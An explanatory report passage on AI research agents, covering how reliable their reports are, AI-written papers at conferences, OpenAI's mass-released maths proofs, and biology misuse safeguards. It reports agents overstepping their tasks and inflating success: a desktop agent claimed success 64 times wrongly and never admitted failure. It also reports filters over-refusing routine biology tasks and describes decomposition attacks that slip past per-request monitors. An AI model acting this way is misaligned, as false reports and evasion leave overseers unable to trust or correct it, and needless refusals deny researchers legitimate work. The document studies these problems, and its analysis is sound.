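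These are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured whether users would have noticed the failures. The direction of the link is also unclear, since people may rate a failure as severe because it would be hidden. Still, the study shows why user surveys are a poor substitute for independent checks. Of the 73 participants asked to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 described a specific one, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 types. After the scenarios reminded them, participants collectively reported having experienced all 23.

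After an agent had gone beyond its task, one participant began to read the list of changed files before accepting any work, "rather than trusting the agent's summary". This habit would suit scientists too, and the second study supports it. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen, as a person would. On 361 tasks, it claimed success 331 times, and 64 of those claims were wrong. Those 64 runs made up most of the 71 failures; six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent could declare that it had failed, but it never did so in about 9,100 model calls. A separate component had refused 20 impossible tasks before the agent started on them.

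On the same tasks, a weaker agent was right in 45% of its claims of success, and the stronger agent in 81%. But the stronger agent's reports may do more harm, because a user who finds that four claims in five are true has less reason to check the next one. The logs were more informative than the final claims. The agent wrote remarks such as "I've been going in circles" in 83% of failed runs, but also in 45% of successful ones. A user who reads only the last message never sees these remarks, though a provenance record would at least preserve them.

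### What scientists want to check, and how long it takes

Trust is a practical obstacle for the companies too. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) reports that 79% of scientists in the company's own interviews named trust and reliability as the main barrier to using AI in research. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops open models and research tools, asked 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences what they would need to see to trust an agent with their own studies.

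Researchers may need to know whether the agent's answer was right, which sources it left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. Several already compared AI summaries with the original papers. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that all 17 were US researchers and that they set no single limit on acceptable use. They came from a network Ai2 built through earlier surveys, so they may be more interested in AI than most scientists.

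Claude Science's two aids cover part of this list. The reviewer compares the work with the plan the user approved, and the record shows which code ran on which files. Omitted sources are much harder to catch, because a paper the agent never found doesn't appear in its record. To notice the omission, the biologist has to search the literature herself or already know the field. Some failures of judgment also take an expert to catch, because every number behind an implausible hypothesis can be correct and traceable. In work with researchers at Providence, a US health system, Ai2 found that its AutoDiscovery system could produce hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense.

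Checking takes time that the agent was supposed to save. Edison allows its experts two hours per analysis. At that rate, checking all 100 statements in the earlier example would take 200 hours and find the 20 errors, or 10 hours per error. Checking only the 20 flagged statements would take 40 hours and find 12 errors, or just over 3 hours per error. Finding the other 8 errors would take another 160 hours, or 20 hours per error, so checking everything makes sense only if one missed error would waste more than about 20 hours of work.

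Whether that leaves a net saving depends on the size of the job. If an analysis used to take 100 hours and now takes 10, as Francis's estimate implies, the biologist could spend up to 90 hours on checking before she lost time overall. That is enough to check the 20 flagged statements and 25 others. Lecoq's literature reviews, which once took up to two years each, leave even more room for checking, because comparing a sentence with the paper it cites is usually quicker than repeating an analysis. But both estimates come from early users quoted in Anthropic's own announcement, and neither user says how many hours went into checking.

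She does not have to check every statement either. If her next experiment tests whether immune cells engulf ageing neurons, she needs to repeat the analysis behind the fall in flippase expression, read the papers on what flippases do, and think hard about whether the fall implies engulfment. She could probably do that in a few days, whereas the experiment would take months.

For small jobs, checking an agent's work can take longer than doing the job yourself. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who had to supervise most of an agent's actions and found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. If the biologist could make a plot in an hour but would need two hours to check the agent's version, she would do better to write the code herself.

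## What happens when generated papers reach journals and conferences?

A scientist who submits an agent's paper without checking it leaves the checking to the reviewers. In peer review, a journal's editor or a conference's organisers send each manuscript to a few experts, usually unpaid, who recommend accepting or rejecting it. Reviewers mostly judge the text and seldom see the record of the agent's run. Given only the text, the Carnegie Mellon auditor did no better than chance at telling flawed agent-written papers from clean ones.

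### The submissions to ICLR 2025

In the best-documented test, Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). The workshop was part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings that accept more preliminary work than the main conference.

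ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed in advance to the submission of AI-generated papers, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the team had decided beforehand to withdraw its papers whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet settled whether they wanted such papers in the same venues as human work.

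One of the three generated papers, about a training method that had failed to help neural networks generalise, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance. According to Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*, another scored 3, 7 and 4 and the third scored 3, 3 and 3, both too low for acceptance. The organisers made no final decision on the first paper because they knew the team would withdraw it, but they said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

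Nobody edited the papers, but people chose the broad topic and picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues point out that the same three papers would have existed without this filtering, at a higher total cost. Even so, the success rate of one in three applies only to papers that humans had selected. Sakana AI wrote in 2025 that the team submitted the three papers it thought best, while Lu and colleagues list only fit with the topic, working code and correct formatting as selection criteria.

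The start-up Autoscience Institute announced its own success at about the same time. Its agent, Carl, had three of four submissions accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*). AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) reports that the papers entered through the Tiny Papers track and needed "minimal human involvement". ICLR had created that track for newcomers without the resources to write a full paper, and moved it into the workshops in 2025 (ICLR, *Tiny Papers in 2025*).

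Sakana AI describes an unnamed rival that is almost certainly Autoscience. It says humans wrote the rival's related-work sections, polished the language and corrected the citations. It also says the reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers anyway. Sakana AI was competing to be first, so its account is not neutral, but it cites the rival's technical report and the published reviews.

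### What one acceptance is worth

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. Three average workshop papers would produce at most one acceptance about 22% of the time (0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3²). The 95% Wilson interval for one success in three runs from 6% to 79%, so the system could perform like a typical workshop author or far worse. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student would manage the same.

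Peer review also depends partly on chance, so a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference had separate committees judge the same submissions. According to the figures that Lu and colleagues use, one committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 17% of those that the other rejected.

Sakana's team reviewed the three papers itself and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. It found several mistakes that an expert would consider embarrassing. One paper credited a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 work by a different author. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, calls the papers "okay but not great".

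The workshop result shows that by early 2025 a system could turn a broad topic into a paper that three experts found acceptable, which had not clearly happened before. The company Intology later claimed that its agent Zochi had passed a considerably harder test, review for the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference, although Scientific American notes that people verified the results and corresponded with the reviewers. The AI Scientist's papers score higher when it uses newer models, but those scores come from the team's own AI reviewer. In 2026, human experts judged two agent-written papers by main-conference standards and rejected both.

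### Cheap to write, slow to review

Generating a weak paper takes little time or money, but reviewing it takes a good deal of work. After the developers of The AI Scientist published their results in *Nature* in March 2026, Clune estimated for Scientific American that the system produces a paper in about 15 hours for about $140. Agent Laboratory's 2025 figure was lower, at $2.33. Schneider says a graduate student might need a full semester for a first workshop paper.

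Suppose a workshop receives 40 human papers and each gets three reviews of three hours, for a total of 360 hours. One person then submits 100 generated papers, which cost $14,000 at Clune's price or $233 at Agent Laboratory's. Reviewing them takes another 900 hours, which brings the total to 1,260 hours, three and a half times the original. If the workshop accepted one in three of the generated papers and 70% of the human ones, 33 of its 61 accepted papers would be generated.

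Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to another venue. If a committee accepts 17% of the papers that another committee would reject, and the decisions are independent, an author who tries six venues has a 67% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.83⁶). Human authors do this too, but they have to wait for each decision and can write only so many papers. An agent can write the next paper while the first is under review. A venue can cap submissions per author or require every author to review in return, but someone who invents co-authors can evade both rules.

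Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expects AI-written papers to make the reviewing burden much worse. The number of such papers is likely to grow. R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (March 2026) reports that Autoscience plans to deploy hundreds of automated researchers. Autoscience's intended customers are companies, which may prefer to keep their results private, so it isn't clear how many of the results would be submitted for publication.

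### Four ways to misuse a generated paper

The simplest misuse is to put one's own name on an agent's paper without disclosing the agent's role. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, 25% of the mathematics preprints on arXiv, the main public server for papers not yet peer reviewed, acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Disclosed use is not this kind of misuse, and many of these authors probably used AI for ordinary help with calculations or wording. But the 25% is a minimum for actual use, since it leaves out everyone who used AI without saying so. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose it.

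Mass submission can burden reviewers even when authorship is disclosed accurately. If each of the 100 papers in the example above correctly stated that an agent wrote it, the reviewers would still have 900 extra hours of work.

Paper mills are businesses that sell places on the author lists of ready-made and often fabricated papers, typically to researchers who need publications for a promotion. Lu and colleagues name inflated credentials as a risk of their own technology. An agent would save a mill the cost of writers. It would also make the papers harder to recognise, because investigators often expose a mill by finding the same images or phrases in several papers, and an agent can produce new ones each time. Such papers are hard to count reliably because both the mill and the buyer have reason to hide where a paper came from.

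Invented references are easier to measure. In Google's 2026 audit, DeepScientist made up about a fifth of its references, while ScientistOne and The AI Scientist v2 made up none. A journal or conference can catch invented references with an automatic lookup before review. The wrong credit for the 1997 network would pass this check because the 2016 work exists. Catching it requires a reader who knows the subject, or a program that compares each cited paper with the sentence that cites it.

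### What a conference can enforce

Sui told Scientific American that ICLR's main conference forbids purely AI-written papers and requires authors who use AI to state clearly how they used it. He also said that conferences and journals usually lack tools that reliably detect AI-generated work. The rule therefore depends on authors being honest. An author who admits that an agent wrote the whole paper is turned away, but could probably have gotten a normal review by claiming that the agent only polished the English.

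Sakana AI adds a watermark to all its generated papers and recommends that others do the same. This helps with users who have no reason to remove the watermark, but it will not stop a paper mill, because anyone can change The AI Scientist's code. Sakana AI has also warned that disclosing that an AI wrote a paper may lead reviewers to judge it more harshly. The workshop organisers handled this by telling reviewers that some papers were AI-written without saying which.

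Journals and conferences could also have an AI read submissions first. Lu and colleagues built a program for this, the Automated Reviewer, which writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into one decision. They checked its decisions against ICLR's, then compared the result to that of the NeurIPS experiment with human committees.

| Reviewer | Papers | Rejected although the conference accepted them | Accepted although the conference rejected them |
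|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer | ICLR 2017–2024 | 17% | 45% |
| Automated Reviewer | ICLR 2025 | 17% | 52% |

The 2025 papers are a cleaner test because the model could not have seen the decisions on them in training. The program and the human committee both score 66% when accuracy on accepted papers and accuracy on rejected papers are averaged, which is Sakana AI's basis for saying that the program matches human reviewers. But the human committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the program accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. The program's mistakes are worse for a venue trying to hold back a flood of weak papers.

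The Automated Reviewer could still save work as a first filter. Of 1,000 submissions to a conference with ICLR's 32% acceptance rate, it would reject about 380, which human reviewers would not have to read. Those 380 would include 54 papers that the conference would otherwise have accepted, about one in six of all the papers it would accept. The filter would save less work once authors adapted, because the Automated Reviewer is part of The AI Scientist, so authors can run it themselves and submit only the papers it accepts.

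In 2025, ICLR offered reviewers automatic AI feedback on their draft reviews, which they could act on or ignore. ICLR reports that reviews became more specific and easier to act on, and that engagement improved. The feedback does not reduce the number of submissions.

Reading the code is a more promising check. In the 936-agent experiment, it exposed serious faults that the papers did not show. The agents' journal paid about four cents per review, so computing costs need not be an obstacle, at least for small computational studies. But conferences would have to require complete code and logs from everyone, which would burden human authors whose data are private.

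### OpenAI publishes the papers and keeps the model

Edison and Anthropic release agents and let users decide what to publish. In October 2026, OpenAI instead published the output of a mathematical system and kept the model to itself. OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, it says, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, as well as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each.

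On 6 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families that can each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure, which used on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot setting. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

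Nobody outside OpenAI can use this model to fill journals with papers or rerun it to check its results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt should count as unverified until others can replicate the results. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had recommended publishing the prompts, but Leech and colleagues found them for only ten of the proofs.

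The success rate is hard to work out for the same reason. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so 372 families would be about 9%. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372, which is about 6% of the problems posed. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published what it judged significant, so the model may have solved others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Without them, a mathematician can't tell which kinds of problem the model is good at, or how often it produces a convincing proof that is wrong.

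On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problem, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

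OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, but the true error rate is unknown because the rest have not all been checked. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and a computer had verified one of the thirty, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a Chilean mathematician, noticed that the ones he read cited other people's work better than before.

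The reading falls on the same small group of people as at a conference, but here no editor decides which papers deserve a reviewer. OpenAI does keep a public history of corrections and promises to fund workshops on the results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have released the computer-verified manuscripts first. Readers would then have had fewer papers, and those papers would have been much less likely to contain mistakes such as a wrong sign.

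### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

The computer verification uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert can fill in, but a formal proof reduces every line to steps so basic that a program can check each one. A sign error that breaks the argument would make the check fail. About 42% of OpenAI's main results (about 156 of 372) came with a formal proof, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. If one expert spent a working week on each of the other 216, checking them would take more than four years.

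Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written in code, which may not be the statement mathematicians care about. Suppose the task is to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem. If someone mistakenly writes "some even number" instead of "every even number" in the code, Lean will accept a one-line proof (4 = 2 + 2). Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements match the original problems. Comparing the statements takes far less time than reading the proofs, but it requires someone who knows both the field and Lean.

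The code can also prove the right theorem with a different proof from the one in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found this in OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two proofs. Until this is resolved, mathematicians who study the paper are relying on an argument that no computer has checked.

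A formal proof does not establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. It doesn't help a reader understand the result either. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not follow a manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

The time needed to produce formal proofs is falling quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in early September, and that by November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised a classification theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers that people had written and peer reviewers had checked. At this pace, most of OpenAI's remaining manuscripts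 could have formal proofs before experts have read them, and the slow part would be checking that the formal statements match those in the manuscripts.

OpenAI has since tried a more cautious approach. On 26 October it announced solutions to three more problems and released the model's output for two of them. It is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so other physicists and mathematicians cannot yet check it for mistakes.

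## How do developers keep agents from helping with dangerous research?

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or methods someone could also use to cause serious harm. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An agent that refused every question about pathogens and toxins would obstruct work on medicines like these, but answering them all would sometimes help someone who intends harm.

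### What an agent adds to the risk

Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot has to work out which questions to ask, judge the answers and fit them together. A research agent does much of this itself, so it can supply planning skills that the user lacks.

Co-Scientist can also use specialist tools. It searches ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins. Both are public, but getting useful answers from them takes training. Google DeepMind is also testing Co-Scientist with AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, in selected collaborations. Some agents now help with laboratory work too. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), by Samuel Schmidgall and a large Google team, describes how Co-Scientist designed a safe way to make a layered material in a semi-automated reactor. That goal was harmless, but connecting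 agents to equipment could leave people less time to intervene before a plan is carried out.

The individual steps of a dangerous project may look like ordinary science. A person can exploit this by requesting the project in innocent-looking pieces, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls a decomposition attack. A safeguard that judges each request separately can miss it. Even when nobody intends harm, a safe research goal can lead the agent to an unsafe hypothesis, a risk that *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) identifies.

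An agent gives its developer more to inspect than a chatbot does. A chatbot user can ask an isolated question without revealing why, whereas Co-Scientist needs a research goal before it can start, and its run produces plans, searches and drafts that a safeguard can check. A user can lie about the goal, but the agent will work towards the stated goal, so the lie has to stay fairly close to what the user really wants for the results to be useful.

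### How much help do novices get?

There is little direct evidence on how much AI helps people in a physical laboratory. The main experiment is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble a standard way of working with viruses. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

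About four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed the workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

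So mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, though they may have helped a little. Few people finished the whole workflow, so the result for it is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial can't rule out that language models nearly tripled a novice's chances of finishing.

The trial is even weaker evidence about trained people using the research agents of 2026. Novices often fail at work done by hand, for instance by contaminating their cells, and written advice can only partly prevent that. A trained scientist already has these skills but may need an experimental design, a data analysis or knowledge of a neighbouring field, which a research agent provides. The models have also improved. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological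 tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere. This is a developer's assessment of its own model, and strong scores on computer-based tests had also led people to expect more from the 2025 models than novices achieved with them. Still, it is a reason not to treat the trial as reassurance about newer systems.

### How Google screens Co-Scientist's work

Google's safeguards for Co-Scientist start with the research goal. Safety classifiers reject goals that appear dangerous or unethical. These classifiers are models that screen requests or outputs and block, reroute or flag the dangerous ones.

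An acceptable goal can still lead to dangerous hypotheses, so the system reviews those too. Gottweis and colleagues list safety among five default criteria, alongside fit with the goal, plausibility, novelty and testability. The reflection agent makes a preliminary safety assessment in its first review, which is meant to discard unsuitable hypotheses before a full literature search. This saves computing, but the first review does not use web search, so the agent has to recognise dangers using only information already in the model. The debates that rank the surviving hypotheses focus on novelty, correctness and testability, so a dangerous hypothesis that passed the first review would probably not lose any debates for being dangerous.

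To test the classifiers, Google used language models to write 1,200 adversarial research goals on 40 biomedical and scientific topics, and just over 2,000 safe ones. The classifiers were supposed to reject the adversarial goals and allow the safe ones. Gottweis and colleagues report that the system "successfully passed all checks" in this preliminary analysis, but they do not say what share of the adversarial goals it caught or what share of the safe ones it wrongly flagged.

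Even if the system made no mistakes in the test, its true failure rate could still be above zero. When a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which would be 0.25% for the adversarial goals and 0.15% for the safe goals. These limits apply only to goals like the ones in the test, and a person who wants to cause harm may write quite differently from a language model asked to imitate one. Google has not published the goals, because they are sensitive, but offers them to researchers on request.

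Google DeepMind later had Co-Scientist independently evaluated for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It used the findings to develop custom classifiers, which flag unethical research goals and reduce the chance that unsafe information reaches the user. The May 2026 announcement does not name the evaluators or include their results, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings were or how well the new classifiers work. Google's decision to build them suggests that passing its own earlier test had not been enough to show the system was safe.

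These filters protect only the system that Google runs. Gottweis and colleagues say they withheld the full source code partly because of the safety implications of unmonitored use. But they published pseudocode and the agents' prompts, so other developers can build similar systems. The safety of those systems will depend on the filters and model each developer chooses.

Google is also working on a safeguard outside the agent. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) says that the company is adapting SynthID, its watermarking technology, to biology, which could let companies that make DNA to order screen for potentially risky sequences designed by AI. The watermark would help only with sequences from systems that apply it.

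### Why rare misuse means many false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier that seems good can produce mostly false flags. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will wrongly flag about 100 requests in every 10,000. Because it catches the one harmful request only 95% of the time, it will produce about 105 false flags for each harmful request it catches.

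If a share π of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, it raises 1 + (1 − π)f / (πc) flags for each harmful request it catches. The table gives this number for a catch rate of 95%.

| Harmful requests | 1% of harmless requests flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 106 | 12 | 2 |
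| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,527 | 1,054 | 106 |

Catching more harmful requests barely changes these numbers. Even a classifier that caught all of them would raise 101 flags per real case in the original example. The false-positive rate and the true frequency of misuse matter far more. Developers can't easily measure how often misuse occurs because they can count only the cases they recognise.

In a test with 1,200 adversarial goals and 2,000 safe ones, the same classifier would raise 1,160 flags, and 98% of them would be correct. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark designed to study it, so they compare monitors by how much misuse each one catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless runs. On decomposition attacks, their best type of monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher suspicion score than a harmless one about 95%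 of the time. But if only one run in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that flagged 10% of the harmless ones would raise more than 1,000 flags for every harmful run it caught.

At a million requests a day, the classifier in the original example would raise about 10,100 flags. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 100 full-time reviewers, and five of the 100 harmful requests would still get through. A developer can avoid most of this work by blocking or rerouting flagged requests automatically, but then about 10,000 harmless requests a day would be blocked or rerouted by mistake.

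Blocking every flagged request in the example stops 105 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it makes sense if answering a harmful request would on average do more than 105 times as much damage as wrongly stopping a harmless one. This is easy to believe for requests that could contribute to a biological weapon, and Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. But many people who ask would fail in the laboratory or could find the answer elsewhere, which lowers the average damage. The case for strict filters therefore depends on how much the model adds to what people could do without it, and the 2025 trial can't show that for current agents.

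### Using evidence from the whole run

A developer can reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many steps. If a certain kind of step is twice as likely in a harmful project as in a harmless one, seeing it once raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000, which is hardly worth acting on. Ten such steps, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 9%. About one in 11 of the runs a reviewer checks would then be a real case, instead of one in 106.

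In practice the steps are not independent. A vaccine researcher may trigger a mild warning at every step because she works on a virus, and a reviewer learns little more from ten warnings with the same innocent cause than from one. A good safeguard would need to detect that her steps all fit a legitimate project.

*SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety module that checks a research agent's work at successive stages and passes a record of the risks it finds to later stages. At each stage, it assigns a risk level, explains it and recommends an action. Before an experiment, it checks the planned tools and protocol for hazards such as dangerous reagents and unsafe settings, and it looks more closely if the planning stage raised a warning. When the agent writes the paper, the module checks the draft for missing safety warnings and for hazardous details that a reader could act on. Keeping this record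 could catch a dangerous project whose parts look innocent, but the module is a language model following written instructions, so it can misjudge the science.

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also puts safeguards at several points. Its research agent refuses high-risk tasks and monitors prompts, exchanges between its component agents and tool use, and an ethical reviewer examines the output. To test such systems, the team wrote 240 high-risk tasks in six scientific domains and 120 more about the risky use of 30 scientific tools. They report that their agent improved safety performance by 35% over earlier AI scientist systems without lowering research quality. This is encouraging, but it comes from the developers' own benchmark, and good research output does not show how often the agent would refuse a harmless project.

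### What filters cost biologists

Our biologist could run into these filters too. To test whether more flippase protects ageing neurons, she might use a harmless modified virus to carry the flippase gene into a mouse's brain, a standard technique in neuroscience. A classifier that reacts to words like "virus" could wrongly flag this as work on a pathogen.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measured how often agents refuse routine and hazardous biology tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a biosecurity hazard. LatchBio tested 16 combinations of models and agent software, which refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so a refusal was, if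 anything, weak evidence that the request was legitimate.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter on requests, before the model reasoned about them. For GPT-5.5, the filter refused 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused only 4% after its own reasoning. The models that refused the most routine tasks also refused the most hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), and LatchBio concludes that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on the biology behind it. Refusals of hazardous tasks rose only slightly when LatchBio asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of these tasks, compared with 13% when asked to perform them. Both figures are low, and the filters blocked so many requests that few of the models' own decisions were left to compare.

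LatchBio's customers work in biology, so it has an interest in more permissive models. Some of the refusals may also have been deliberate. A task from a published paper can still be dual-use. The gap between routine and hazardous tasks also widened as the work called for stricter laboratory containment, up to the second-highest level. A provider could reasonably refuse to help strangers with such work. But deliberate refusals don't explain why the filters let through so many of the concealed hazards.

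Anthropic has tried to make its filter more precise. At Fable 5's launch, a classifier sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. As a safety margin, Anthropic had deliberately set the classifier to also catch requests that were very likely harmless. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in more detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data created from these rules. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

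This 85% drop covers all biology fallbacks, not just mistaken ones. Given how broad the original filter was, most of the requests that the new one no longer reroutes were probably harmless. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish the share the classifier misses. A classifier can reduce its false positives by letting more requests through, so users need both the false positive rate and the miss rate to know whether it has become more accurate.

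The update also does little for professional researchers. Anthropic expects it to help mainly with clinical tasks and everyday questions, such as interpreting lab results or learning biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to Opus 5, the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To address this, the company is vetting researchers and giving them access with looser filters.

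A false-positive rate also depends on what the developer prohibits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because a policy change allows the newer model to look for software vulnerabilities. A company that prohibited all virology could block every vaccine researcher and still report very few false positives, because those blocks would count as correct under its policy.

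False positives are a bigger problem for research agents than for chatbots because one run can involve hundreds of calls to the model. If its mistakes were independent, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps would probably raise at least one false flag in an average Kosmos run. Blocking a flagged step might stop the run. Rerouting it to a weaker model lets the run continue, but the user should know which part of the analysis that model did. Anthropic's biology fallbacks are visible to users, but in another area it initially used hidden safeguards, which it said could be targeted more narrowly. In June 2026 it called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. A hidden switch between models would also leave a scientist with an incomplete record of how her results were produced.

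Filters can also flag people whom the model has already refused. Pramod and colleagues built 1,644 test runs of this kind, each of which copies the start of a harmful run and then has the agent refuse. A monitor that reads only the user's messages and the tools' output gets the same text up to the refusal as in the original run, so by then it will have raised the same flags. These flags may still help find people who keep trying, but they don't mean that the agent helped anyone, and a developer who counts them will overestimate how much harm its monitor prevents. Similarly, if a model wrongly refuses our biologist's legitimate question about a gene-carrying virus, a monitor that reacts to the same words could also mark her as a suspicious user.

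## Who is given access, and on what conditions?

Filters like Google's and Anthropic's apply the same rules to a request whoever makes it. A developer that knows its users can apply different rules to different people, and OpenAI relies on this for GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the June 2026 version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and its main safeguard was trusted access, the vetting of customers. OpenAI still trained the model to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, but it did not add the automated monitors it uses in its widely available models to block unsafe answers in real time.

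### Four release choices

Anthropic opened Claude Science to anyone with a paid plan. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) notes that the app gives no special access to the models behind it. The models' usual filters therefore presumably apply.

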